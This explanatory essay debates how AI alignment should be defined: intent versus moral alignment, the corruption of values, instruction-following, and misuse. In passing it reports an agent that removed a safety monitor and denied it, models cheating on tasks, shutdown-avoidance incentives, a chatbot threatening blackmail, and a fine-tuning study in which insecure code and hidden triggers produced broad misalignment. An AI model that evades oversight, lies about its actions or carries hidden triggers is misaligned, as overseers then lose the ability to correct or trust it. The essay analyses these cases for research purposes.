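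Dai's more practical concern was that readers who know only one of the definitions might hear that a researcher is cautiously optimistic about alignment, assume that this includes the moral questions, and conclude that the whole problem is easier than the researcher thinks. Christiano granted that the term had "inertia behind it", so the choice of a definition was never quite neutral. Both men said they would be happy if everyone used "beneficial AI" for the broad problem, but not everyone did. Dai had also suggested adding an adjective, and Christiano's later use of "intent alignment" comes close to that.

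### How an aligned AI could corrupt its operator's values

Late in 2018, Dai described two ways AI might change people's values for the worse, and said that approaches to AI safety were not taking them into account. He started from a known weakness of machine learning systems, which often fail on unfamiliar inputs even when they do well on inputs like their training data. They do worst on adversarial examples, which are inputs found by searching for the system's mistakes. Dai saw no reason to think that human values are more reliable. People may judge sensibly only in a small range of situations and badly in almost all others.

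An AI could push its operator out of that range without meaning to. It might give H so much power so quickly that H's moral development cannot keep up, or invent pastimes far harder to resist than today's video games and social media. An AI that searches for whatever H would like best is in effect searching for adversarial examples. And if H asks for help with a moral question, the AI might sincerely offer an extremely persuasive but wrong argument.

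Other people's AIs could do the same thing on purpose, since in a world with many AIs, each owner can gain by using them to change what everyone else values. Dai thought the attacker would have the advantage, because it is easy to measure whether a target has adopted a view and therefore easy to train an AI to make that happen. The defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to define the difference. H could refuse all contact with the outside world, but that would also end most of H's moral growth. Dai expected people with simple values to do better in such a contest than people with complicated values they are unsure of.

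One reader asked how a value system could be misaligned with itself, since it seems to be the standard for judging everything else. The answer depends on which sense of "wants" we use. If only current wants count, an AI that turns H into an addict and then supplies the drug has given H what H wants. In Christiano's idealized sense, the AI has failed, because H would not have chosen to become an addict. So an intent-aligned AI would try not to corrupt H's values, and would corrupt them only by mistake.

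It would still be an unusually bad kind of honest mistake, because much of the case for leaving competence out of alignment depends on the operator's ability to notice and correct errors. H will complain about getting the wrong fruit, but if H's values have changed, H may be delighted with the result.

Shah thought the comparison between people and machine-learning systems was weaker than it looked. He expected people's quick intuitions to be "horribly wrong" in unfamiliar settings, but said people can also reason explicitly and often know when they don't understand a situation well enough. Dai replied that this safeguard already fails quite often, because intuition and explicit reasoning can both be wrong in the same direction. He suggested Nazism, cults and conspiracy theories as cases in which some people had exploited the weaknesses of others, and said an AI could search for such weaknesses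 much harder. Shah agreed on balance, but noted that explicit reasoning had served people well in environments very unlike the one they evolved in.

Christiano accepted that people behave badly on some inputs, but he wanted Dai to give a positive argument that the risk was very large. He sketched one version of such an argument himself, in which human values may have become resistant to the kinds of change that occur in nature but not to new kinds, so the changes of a single generation might destroy half of the future's value. He did not endorse that figure. He also disliked the word "corruption", because people tend to hear it as a demand that values never change.

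They also disagreed about what follows if most people do not care how their values change. Christiano thought that, on the face of it, this makes research less valuable, since fewer people would use the results. Dai thought it might make research more valuable, because the designers of AI systems have more influence over how indifferent users' values develop, and it is easier to persuade a small number of designers than the whole public. Christiano agreed that indifference makes influence easier to gain, but pointed out that some of this influence is just taken from somebody else.

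### Shah's two kinds of operator

Shah's own defence of leaving moral questions for later was about the people who will use the AI. He agreed with Dai that humanity will eventually have to solve metaphilosophy, which means working out how to make progress on philosophical questions and recognise a good answer. He then considered two extreme cases.

In one, the AI's operators see that they need to do this, and a well-motivated AI is good enough. It stays deferential, learns more, and offers arguments its operators have not considered, if it thinks those arguments are probably true. Shah expected people who no longer had to worry about food, shelter or disease to make progress given enough time.

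In the other case, the operators see no need for moral inquiry, and Shah was very pessimistic that the AI would do it unasked. He presented Dai with a dilemma about any technical safeguard for people's values. If the operator would want the safeguard on reflection, an AI with the right motives should be enough to provide it. If the operator would not want it even on reflection, the designer has no obvious source for the AI's instructions, and the operator has no reason to run such an AI. Shah concluded that the remaining problem was mostly social, and suggested either persuading everybody to be cautious or having one group gain a decisive lead and enforce caution.

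Dai asked why the same reasoning did not make alignment itself unimportant. If people can agree to put off dangerous uses of AI until they have done enough philosophy, they should also be able to put off AI until somebody has worked out how to align it. Shah replied that halting AI development interferes with something already under way, whereas there were no established norms about how to use advanced AI. Shah also argued that people find it easier to give up what they do not yet have, so a society about to get a four-hour working day might agree to delay full automation. Dai then asked whether, before AI research began, the same argument should have led people to expect humanity to hold off. He thought coordination would most likely fail, so more people should also be looking for technical solutions.

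Dai's best point was that trying to help with philosophy is easy and "actually helping seems much harder". He wanted AI that is at least as good at philosophical questions as at technical ones, so that its user could ask whether a new technology was likely to corrupt them, or whether a stirring argument was sound or merely manipulative. This answers the half of Shah's dilemma in which the operator welcomes the help, because good intentions don't make an AI good at ethics. It doesn't answer the other half, because someone who never asks whether an argument is manipulative benefits from such an AI only if it raises the subject itself.

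### Christiano's figures in 2021

By 2021, Christiano's estimates for the two problems were much closer together. In the interview with Filan that December, he guessed that the failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. Earlier that year, in an online exchange with Dai, he had guessed that people would lose about 10% of the future's potential value through "easy" failures of deliberation, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% through "hard" ones. He rated the problem of failed deliberation as a whole as comparably important to AI alignment and thought it received between a tenth and a hundredth of the investment. He still gave it a lower priority than Dai did. But these numbers are hard to reconcile with the 2018 judgment that such problems were much less urgent, unless such problems are also much harder to make progress on.

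Christiano used "deliberation" to mean people thinking about what they want, learning from one another and settling their disagreements. He told Filan that deliberation resembles alignment in that humanity does not get many tries at either. He found the prospect of a wrong turn frightening even without assuming moral realism. If he were told that a world with AI and a world without it would reach different views of what is good, he would not know which to trust.

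He saw intent alignment as part of the remedy. If people could hand over moneymaking, politics and war to AIs that really work for them, they could take their time deciding what they want, without the pressure to win determining their choice. But persuasion makes it hard to separate deliberation from competition, because people need to hear one another's arguments in order to deliberate, and every argument is also a chance to manipulate. A reader added that intent-aligned AIs make the problem worse in one respect. If an AI does whatever its operator intends, anyone who wants to control the AI has a reason to manipulate the operator.

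Dai put the loss at "easily" more than 50%. He doubted that people reason well unless competition forces them to, and he thought people hold beliefs partly to show who they are, so standards of reasoning drift as fashions in clothing do. He already saw serious backsliding. Christiano saw little evidence that such backsliding tends to be permanent. He was more afraid that AI would let people lock in a view before they had finished thinking about it, so he was inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment. Neither had much to base a percentage on, and Dai acknowledged that nobody can observe the far future.

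### Gabriel's case against loading values later

Christiano's second reason for leaving out moral correctness, that moral questions need different techniques, assumes that moral and technical work can proceed separately. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, disputes this in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He divides alignment into a technical part, how to encode values in an AI so that it reliably does what it should, and a normative part, which values to encode. He uses the term "simple thesis" for the idea that engineers can solve the technical part now and "load" whatever values they like later, and notes that people who accept it are tempted to put off the philosophy.

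Gabriel argues that the choice of a training method may already favour some moral theories over others. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. This closely resembles act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness overall. Rights-based theories hold that nobody may do certain things to a person, however much good would come of it, and it may be hard to guarantee that a system built to maximize a total will respect such limits. Kant's ethics requires an agent to understand what a reason is and to test its own reasons. Gabriel concludes that developers who want a system open to many values may have to design for it deliberately.

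Gabriel only says that this is possible, and part of his argument is dated. In 2020 most artificial agents were far from grasping reasons, but today's language models discuss Kant fluently. His point that it is hard to hold an optimizer to a limit still applies, since models have cheated on tasks after being told not to. His argument is also stronger against the simple thesis than against Christiano, who never proposed loading a moral theory into an AI. An AI that is trying to do what H wants will respect people's rights if H wants it to. It is a separate, experimental question whether training can produce an AI that follows intent without acquiring values of its own.

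Gabriel also argues that having the AI learn from people does not avoid moral philosophy, though it may seem to. Somebody must still decide whose behaviour the AI should learn from, and whether to include people who are plainly unethical. No amount of data about what people do or believe can settle what they ought to do, since all of them could be mistaken.

Gabriel then lists six things an AI could align with: a person's instructions, their expressed intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their objective interests, and moral values. Christiano's idealized wants are closest to the fourth. Gabriel takes his objection to that option from David Hume, who held that a person can be fully informed, reason flawlessly about how to get what they want, and still want to harm themselves or others. This seems right. H may watch the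 film about the calves and still order the veal, so even after idealizing H, we would have to ask whether H's aims are good.

Gabriel prefers to align AI with moral principles, but he does not think anyone must first find the true ones. Because people hold many reasonable but conflicting beliefs about value, he looks for principles they could accept as fair. This makes the task political as well as philosophical, and no operator can do it alone.

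Later reviews of the field have mostly agreed with him that the technical and normative parts of the problem are connected. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) argues that separating the two is a convenient way to narrow a paper's scope but obscures how they interact. The review found less research on the normative side, and most of that was conceptual and didn't offer procedures that anybody could follow. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, is dissatisfied with the distinction itself, because calling part of the problem "normative" doesn't help anyone choose between values. LaCroix would ask instead whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is sacrificed to achieve it.

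LaCroix sorts misalignment by whether it comes from badly specified objectives, from what people cannot find out about the system, or from conflicts over whose interests count. A system can do well on two of these and fail on the third, but LaCroix describes the three as separable in analysis and not independent in practice. For example, predictive policing software that learns from biased arrest records has a bad objective, and the communities it affects most have the least chance to correct it. Similarly, Christiano's distinction between trying to do right and knowing what is right is sound, but it doesn't guarantee that the two problems will stay separate while people work on them.

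### Whether moral philosophy has to come first

A 2025 essay written for a course on AI safety and ethics goes much further than Gabriel, arguing that deploying superintelligent AI would most likely end in moral catastrophe even if the AI were perfectly intent-aligned. The argument starts from the fact that people want incompatible things. When a child hits another with a foam sword, the sword does what its owner intends, and little harm follows. The atomic bombs of 1945 also did what was intended, and killed roughly 200,000 people. A more powerful tool can turn a smaller moral error into an atrocity. The essay concludes that, since we do not know what our goals ought to be, we must not give powerful AI any goals, and should stop building it until we have made much more progress in moral philosophy.

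The essay is right that an AI's obedience does not make its orders good. But its conclusion is demanding, because people have always had to act without knowing what their goals ought to be. Its assumption that moral alignment is safer than intent alignment is also doubtful. *Safe AI and moral AI* argues that safety, in the sense of not unduly harming or endangering people, is conceptually independent of moral alignment. Some people concentrate on intent alignment because they think that, with present training methods, a sufficiently powerful AI would seek power whatever goal its makers chose. In that case, the right moral theory would be of no use until somebody had solved intent alignment.

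Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, gave a fuller reply in January 2026 in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. He agrees that a good future probably depends on getting many philosophical questions right, such as which beings matter morally. But he doesn't think anyone has to answer them now, or even know how they will eventually be answered. People need to take the next few steps well without knowing the whole path, as they have always had to. He thinks some writers on alignment have confused it with solving the entire future in advance.

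Carlsmith adds that most philosophical mistakes are survivable. People often get everyday questions about honesty wrong without causing a catastrophe. An AI does not need subtle philosophy to recognise that the worst things it might do, such as killing everyone or lying about its motives, are bad. If it is unsure about a harder case, it can often ask. Its concept of honesty only has to hold up under the pressure the AI puts on it, which is much less if the AI is merely trying to be honest than if it is trying to be as honest as possible.

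His main exception is manipulation, which Dai had raised as a problem in 2018. Carlsmith thinks it would be an existential catastrophe if AIs systematically manipulated people, and that philosophers do not understand well where manipulation begins. Brainwashing clearly counts, but it is less clear whether emotional rhetoric does. A very capable AI will face such questions constantly, because it will be able to predict how people respond to whatever it says. Often it will not be able to ask for guidance, because the situation may be too complicated to explain or there may be no time. Worst of all, the AI may know that H will give opposite answers depending on how it phrases the question, so asking could itself be manipulative.

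Carlsmith wants AIs that extend human concepts to new cases in ways people would endorse on reflection. He splits the task into capability, being able to do this kind of philosophy, and disposition, actually doing it. He expects AIs to gain the capability by default and worries more about disposition. This complicates Christiano's exclusion of moral correctness, because if Carlsmith is right, the harder part of the moral problem is what the AI is disposed to do, which is much closer to trying than to knowing.

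Dai is less confident that the moral questions can wait. His *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025) distinguishes problems that company leaders and governments can easily understand from those they cannot. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI while a problem they understand is still unsolved, so solving one of those problems brings the release forward and leaves less time for the obscure ones. Dai thought of this while trying to work out why he felt bad about Carlsmith joining Anthropic, although he had long wanted more philosophers to work on alignment. His *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list published the same month, includes the corruption of values by power and by manipulation, so in his view seven years of argument had not made these problems familiar to company leaders and governments.

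One commenter doubted that leaders delay releases because of problems they understand. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If obvious faults don't delay a release, then fixing them doesn't speed it up, and Dai's argument against working on them is much weaker.

The same commenter thought that people could leave most of Dai's philosophical problems until after they build advanced AI, as long as the AI lets them correct it. In a draft posted in reply to *Reminder morality is unsolved*, Dai explained why he does not expect this to be so simple. He feared that people thought he meant fairly technical questions, like those in decision theory, where they might reasonably hope for an AI's help. For him, the central problems are what morality is and how philosophy makes progress. Elsewhere Dai has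 said that a solution would probably take a breakthrough so convincing that everyone comes to agree with it, and that people's moral views are in large part a contest for status, which few of them will admit.

That is a much higher bar than Gabriel's, which is to find principles that people can accept while they still disagree. The philosopher Will MacAskill, interviewed by Wiblin (2026), also thinks we should proceed without agreeing on what the best future is. He argues against aiming for any particular utopia, because locking in today's best guesses could also lock in errors that nobody can yet see.

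The commenter who recommended keeping an AI open to correction acknowledged a drawback. Even if philosophers find the right answers and developers build them into an AI, the public could demand that somebody use this openness to replace them with wrong ones. Another reader observed that the values that have to be right are then those of whoever decides when to correct the AI.

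## Whether an AI can be trained to follow intent without values of its own

Postponing the moral questions is practical only if developers can train an AI to serve its operator without also giving it moral values. If the training that makes a system obedient also makes it kinder or crueller, researchers have to work on obedience and moral values together, however they define alignment.

Knowing about values is different from having them. A waiter can know what a vegan won't eat without being a vegan. An AI that works for H needs to know a lot about H's values, since even a simple request makes little sense without some idea of what H cares about. People disagree about whether the AI also has to care about anything apart from serving H.

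### Herd's case for following instructions

In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), alignment researcher Seth Herd argued that an AI may not need values of its own to follow intent. By artificial general intelligence (AGI), he means a system that has goals, understands itself and keeps learning. He proposes that its central goal should be to do what the person in charge has told it to do, and what that person would tell it to do now or later. He calls this "do what I mean and check".

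His example is a good employee. A good assistant who is quite certain that H, deep down, wants a holiday still won't clear H's diary for a month without asking, because H would probably dislike someone else making that decision. If H asks for a European branch of the business, the assistant will present a plan before committing the budget, because spending it all would leave H unable to change course.

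This target is narrower than Christiano's. Christiano's aligned AI tries to do what H wants, in a slightly idealized sense, while Herd's AI only learns what people tend to mean by what they say. Herd doesn't want the AI to have a general wish to be helpful, because it would then act on its own idea of what helps. H can ask for particular kinds of help instead.

Herd thinks making an AI follow instructions is easier than giving it human values because nobody has to state those values precisely enough to govern the far future. People can choose the next few steps and leave the hard questions for a long period of reflection. The approach also tolerates more error. Instructions include "stop", "tell me the truth" and "check with me before you do anything important", so even a system that follows them only roughly can help people find its flaws and retrain it, whereas a system that pursues a slightly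 wrong picture of human flourishing has no such reason to cooperate.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Joe Carlsmith describes the goal as building AI that follows our instructions in safe ways, and says that what matters most for this is a motivation to reject "rogue behavior". Because that motivation applies to the AI's actions and not to distant outcomes, the AI doesn't need the right vision of the future. But the motivation is arguably a value, and the AI has to keep it even when acting against it would help with the task. Carlsmith's version of instruction-following therefore still includes some morality, though it leaves out most of it.

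Companies also have a commercial reason to choose Herd's target. One commenter on his post argued that customers want an AI that helps with their plans, and that few would pay for one that worked on whatever was best for humanity. Another commenter objected that search engines already remove material many users want, in line with wider social values. The first replied that a limit on a service is different from its purpose, since a search engine that filters its results is still meant to find what the user asked for.

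Herd lists several ways his plan could fail. An AI that took the goal to an extreme might kill H after the first instruction, so that nobody could interrupt the work. An AI that wants to follow H's future instructions has a reason to avoid being shut down, even if H has just told it to shut down. Herd hopes people can deal with such problems by asking the right questions while the AI is still fairly weak, which requires months or years between near-human and superhuman ability. Telling the system to be honest won't help if it is already deceiving people.

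One commenter objected that nobody can quickly check the answers to some questions, such as which politician to elect. The AI can give the true answer or the welcome one, and will claim either is true. The commenter doubted that telling the AI to be truthful would do much for people who are not deeply motivated to hear unwelcome things, and recommended research on instruction-following and on AI with good values in parallel. Herd replied that the people in charge of the first such systems would not be especially foolish, and that the AI's own wisdom would grow. This addresses the worry about careless users better than the worry about flattery, because an AI guided only by H's approval is least reliably honest when H most needs honesty.

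Herd thought that pausing AI development would probably be wiser than following his plan. In a later post, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, he judged the approach less easy than he had before but more likely to be tried, and said that it was already the main target in practice. One reader replied that the approach only seems to avoid the difficulty of values. The reader has a point, but it shows only that the AI needs to know H's values, not that it needs values of its own.

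### Emergent misalignment

Herd's proposal assumes that developers can train one chosen motivation into a system without disturbing much else. The best-known evidence against this comes from an experiment on computer code, released in February 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model a little further on examples of one kind. In each example, a user asks for help with ordinary code, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning the hole.

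The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as the researchers had trained it to do, while the original model rarely did. It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for its philosophical views, it said that AI should enslave humans, and on other questions it sometimes gave harmful or violent advice. Betley and colleagues call this "emergent misalignment", and they found it in other models too, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

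The 20% applies to questions that the researchers selected, so it doesn't measure how often the model would misbehave in everyday use. The model also answered the same questions acceptably about four times in five. Training had made the model much worse, but had not given it a settled plan to harm people.

The control experiment matters most for the definition of alignment. Betley and colleagues trained another copy on insecure code, but this time the user asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. That copy did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did a copy trained on secure code. Insecure code alone was not enough to cause the change. It mattered whether the assistant was giving users what they had asked for or secretly giving them something worse.

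Malicious and incompetent programmers both leave security holes, so an outsider who saw only the code could not tell them apart. The fine-tuned model behaved more like a malicious programmer. It also recommended enslaving humanity, which incompetence at coding would not explain.

Christiano's distinction between motives and other properties of an AI gets some support from this. Training a model to comply with an odd but legitimate request left its behaviour elsewhere intact, while training it to betray the user did not. Betley and colleagues also compared their model with "jailbroken" models, which had learned to accept harmful requests, and found that the two kinds behaved differently. So a model can become more willing to do what a bad user wants without becoming hostile to people in general. (Whether developers should want such a model is a question about misuse.)

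The spread seems to depend on training, not just on the examples in the model's prompt. According to a referee's summary in *Nature*'s *Peer Review File*, the effect did not appear with in-context learning, in which the prompt includes the examples but the model itself is unchanged. Buggy examples in a prompt did affect Codex, but only the quality of its code.

In another version of the experiment, the examples contained insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The resulting model gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present. A tester who didn't know about the trigger could have concluded that the model was faithfully serving its users.

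### Why the training spreads

A model trained on the harmful examples, which cover only one subject, could learn to misbehave on that subject or to misbehave generally. Either would match the examples during training, but the narrow lesson seems more natural.

According to Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), researchers found that models favour the general lesson over the narrow one. The general solution had a lower loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and small disturbances to the model did less to undo it. Similarly, an actor may find it easier to play a villain than a decent man who turns villainous only when the conversation reaches computer security. Different training runs also ended up with the same internal representation of general misalignment. AI safety experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict that narrow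 training would have such broad effects.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's existing safety training, so the model loses restraint more than it acquires malice. The control experiment is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of this explanation, because training on insecure code should have eroded the safety training regardless of who asked for the code. Erosion could still be part of the explanation if it happens mainly when the examples conflict with what the earlier training taught about treating users well. Betley and colleagues say their own experiments explain some of the mechanism but leave many aspects unresolved.

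None of this shows that an AI can't follow intent without values of its own. The models in these experiments had already learned from their developers to be helpful and avoid harm, and the researchers then damaged those tendencies. They did not try to build a model that cared only about its operator's intent, so we don't know whether such a model would be stable, or whether it would pick up a broader character from the human writing it was trained on.

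The insecure-code experiments make it harder to leave the moral problem to others, because a team working only on obedience could alter a model's wider conduct without testing for it. Developers might also benefit from this effect, if training on a few kinds of good behaviour makes a model better in general. But the experiments tested whether harmful behaviour spreads, and developers would need separate evidence that good behaviour does too.

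### Why Anthropic gives its model values

Anthropic considered a target close to Herd's and decided against it. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and behaviour the company intends for its model Claude. The document is used in training, and they write that "its content directly shapes Claude's behavior".

The alternative they discuss is an AI that has as few values of its own as possible and cares only about conforming to an outside source, such as a person, an institution or a document. They grant that this has a real advantage, because such an AI is less likely to resist human control for the sake of its own values.

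They worry, however, that if such an AI stopped conforming in some situation, it would have no other ethical grounding to fall back on. They also worry that training for obedience and indifference could generalise badly, and that a mind without values would be less like human minds, which are the only minds of this sort we have much experience with.

Betley's insecure-code experiments bear on the worry about generalisation. Askell and colleagues give a milder example, in which a developer teaches Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't serve the person. Claude might learn from this that it is the kind of entity that puts protecting itself ahead of looking after others. Betley's results make this kind of generalisation more plausible. They don't show that obedience training causes it, and the control suggests that complying with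 a legitimate request can be harmless.

Like Carlsmith in his own essay, Askell and colleagues don't think anyone has to settle moral philosophy first. They hope Claude can be ethical in practice, though Anthropic still has to decide what counts as good practice.

The constitution nonetheless tells Claude to give human oversight priority over its other ethical values when they conflict. Claude may disagree, and may refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not use deception or sabotage to escape correction. Askell and colleagues give the reason in a passage that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*: "we worry that our efforts to give Claude good enough ethical values will fail."

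The two halves of this design back each other up. If Claude's values turn out to be bad, people can still correct it, and if it stops accepting correction, its values may still keep it from doing terrible things. This works best when the two halves fail independently. Emergent misalignment is a reason to doubt that they would, since training on one narrow task damaged many kinds of behaviour at once. Two safeguards are probably still better than one, but together they could protect much less than they seem to.

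### Why OpenAI starts from intent

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that OpenAI's models should do more than interpret specific instructions because they now take more consequential actions. They need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations the instructions don't cover, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight".

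The Spec has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls faithfulness "the foundation of this approach" (quoted in Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within what developers allow. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that developers and users can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

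OpenAI doesn't rely more on the model's own judgment because of concerns about human agency. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage that explains this. A model that takes instructions literally, or seeks only immediate approval, is of little use in situations nobody foresaw. But "a model that privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces that person's judgment with its own. If a user writes an angry email they may later regret, for example, the Spec says the model can point this out and help them reconsider, but it should not treat its prediction of their second thoughts as a decision they have already made.

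The Spec's approach is close to Herd's good employee, and more cautious about idealizing H's preferences than some readings of Christiano. If H orders veal, a model that follows the Spec might mention the calves' welfare, but it would not refuse because a wiser H would not want veal.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* had drawn a similar line in March 2026, treating benefit to humanity as the company's goal and not one that its models should pursue autonomously. The new Spec also requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to report signs that they or their overseers are going wrong. So both companies want their models to remain correctable, and neither wants a model that obeys every order. They differ more on cases that the limits and instructions don't cover. In those cases, OpenAI wants the model to look to what people intend, while Anthropic also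 relies on the model's own ethical character.

Mowshowitz thinks the revision widened this difference. He describes the Spec as principles and rules of action, and the constitution as emphasizing character and virtue. He regrets that OpenAI removed a section telling the model to love humanity. OpenAI had classed the deletions as style guidance, but he objects that loving humanity is not a style. Still, a model that has to minimize harm, be honest and act with care has values. Like Carlsmith's version of instruction-following, the Spec centres on intent and adds the values needed to make that safe.

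OpenAI says it is exploring new training methods to teach the five values and will share results later, so there is little public evidence yet about whether its approach generalises better than Anthropic's. It also says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin reports that a week before the update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

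The old Spec would have distinguished between misaligned goals and an error in execution as the cause of a failure like this. The new one groups both as failures that originate with the model. Mowshowitz would have kept them separate, and the monitor case supports him. An agent might remove a monitor by accident, but the false denial needs a separate explanation, and a developer would respond differently to a clumsy agent than to one hiding what it had done.

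## Leaving out misuse

Christiano's definition does not require an AI to refuse any request, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to refuse some. Under the definition, an AI that tries its best to help a fraudster is intent-aligned with the fraudster, regardless of how much the victims lose.

### An AI that helps a fraudster

Suppose H is a fraudster who asks an AI to write to pensioners, posing as their bank, and tell them to move their savings to a "safe" account that H controls. H hides nothing from the AI. The AI writes a persuasive letter to each pensioner and improves the letters when the first ones fail.

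If the operator, H, wants pensioners' money and the AI knowingly chooses its words to help H get it, the AI is trying to do what H wants, so it is intent-aligned. The definition mentions only the AI and H, so the harm to the pensioners doesn't affect whether the AI is aligned. The same reasoning applies if H is a dictator and the AI draws up lists of dissidents to arrest.

In Christiano's idealized sense of "what H wants", H doesn't want to carry out the plan if H would drop it on learning that one of the pensioners will lose her home. But if H already knows that and doesn't care, H still wants the money in this sense.

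*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise treats misuse as something that can happen while a system follows its user's instructions. What matters is how much the AI adds to what the user could do alone, which the paper represents schematically:

Effective capability = f (user's own capability, AI's capability, outside access)

"Outside access" includes tools and information. The formula isn't based on numerical data, but it helps explain why the same AI is more dangerous when some people use it than when others do. A fraudster who has stolen a bank's customer list but writes clumsy letters gains much more from an AI that writes well than a fluent writer with no list does.

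Misuse also differs from an honest mistake in that better data would not prevent it. In two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, flight software called MCAS pushed the plane's nose down because faulty sensor data indicated that the nose was too high, and more than 300 people died. One could call MCAS aligned, since it did what its designers intended with the data it had, although it is a stretch to say that such simple software was trying to do anything. Correct data would have saved the passengers, but better data about the pensioners would only help the fraudster's AI rob them.

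### The same letters under two operators

Most fraudsters will use an AI somebody else built. Suppose a company trained this one and told it never to help with fraud. Christiano's definition applies to any operator, and the operator could be the fraudster who types the request or the company that set the rules. If it is the company, an AI that knowingly writes the letters is misaligned because it is doing something its operator forbade, even though the letters and the pensioners' losses are the same in either case.

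If the company is the operator, whether the AI is intent-aligned also depends on what the AI believes. The fraudster might tell it that the letters are for a course that teaches bank staff to recognise scams. If the AI believes this, and the company allows such training material, the AI is mistaken about the letters but still trying to follow the company's rule.

| What the AI does | If the operator is the fraudster | If the operator is the company |
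|---|---|---|
| Writes the letters, knowing their purpose | Aligned | Misaligned |
| Writes the letters, believing they are for a course | Aligned | Aligned, but mistaken |
| Openly refuses | Misaligned | Aligned |
| Pretends to help, but writes letters that nobody would believe | Misaligned | Depends on whether the company wants its AI to deceive criminals |

An example from Bengio and colleagues also shows that alignment depends on whose intentions count, which they judge from context. An early version of a chatbot told a user, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you." They call the chatbot misaligned because nobody intended it to produce such a message. If the user had asked for a blackmail letter to send to a neighbour, the same words would have been aligned with the user's intentions but presumably still misaligned with the company's.

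Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat the developer as the operator, which makes training a model to refuse criminals part of alignment. But this works only while users and developers are different people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that anyone who can download a model, or train it further through a company's service, is in much the same position as its designers. A tiny amount of extra training can undo the behaviour a company has trained into a model. A fraudster who removes the refusals this way has in effect become the model's developer, so the letters are aligned whether the operator is the user or the developer.

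### Reasons for the exclusion

Christiano's two reasons for a narrow definition, urgency and technique, were about broader definitions in general. He did not apply them to misuse in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, so an argument that does is a reconstruction.

Another reconstructed reason is that choosing good users can't make an AI safe if it isn't trying to do what they want. Suppose a government licenses a powerful AI only to hospitals with spotless records. The licence is a useful safeguard if the AI is trying to do what the hospital wants, but otherwise the hospital's good record has no bearing on what the AI will do. On this view, people have to solve alignment before they can get much benefit from controlling who uses AI.

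Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make a related argument. They think catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard without any alignment, because nobody can carry out a long plan with an AI that doesn't reliably do what they want. The misuse problem therefore arises partly from success at alignment. This is a good reason to treat the two problems separately, but it doesn't mean that work on misuse can wait. Alignment comes in degrees, and an AI might follow instructions well enough to help with one terrible attack while still being too unreliable to run a hospital.

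Christiano has given a version of the argument that misuse is a matter for law and security, though he was talking about policy, not his definition. In a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he speculated about how many people could have access to advanced AI without killing each other. He suggested starting with the areas where destroying is easier than defending. Governments could restrict the physical means of doing harm, much as they already stop private citizens from building tanks. They could also limit what people may ask of an AI. He thought it would be fairly easy to ban asking how to murder a million people, but that persuasion was much messier because ordinary people also want help persuading others.

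He expected that such rules would eventually need international agreements. He thought they might last a very long time but would fail at some point, as AI made possible more kinds of harm than anyone had foreseen. He called alignment his "one little slice" of the problem, so he was not claiming that the rest would solve itself. His approach is much less useful against a dictator, who makes the law, than against a fraudster, who is already breaking it.

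The techniques for preventing misuse differ only partly from those for alignment. Checking customers' identities, prosecuting fraudsters and guarding dangerous materials have little in common with shaping an AI's motives. But companies also use their main alignment methods to prevent misuse. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training on people's ratings that produced InstructGPT, and constitutional AI, in which a model does the rating according to written principles. Companies use both methods to make a model helpful and honest and to make it refuse dangerous requests, and they may do this in the same training run.

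Another of Christiano's reasons was his worry that if companies presented very cautious models as successes of alignment, people who found those models frustrating would come to think that "alignment" meant "making AI systems inoffensive". Casper, in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, quotes this passage without disputing it, though he objects to treating the two kinds of work as separate. The worry is fair, because a model's refusal to discuss poisons with a crime novelist is irritating but is poor evidence about whether a more powerful successor would try to seize control.

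### Whether alignment is dual-use

In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Christiano whether alignment is dual-use, meaning that it serves harmful purposes as well as good ones. If a company publishes a method such as constitutional AI, an authoritarian government could use it and add a principle that the model must never contradict Mao Zedong Thought.

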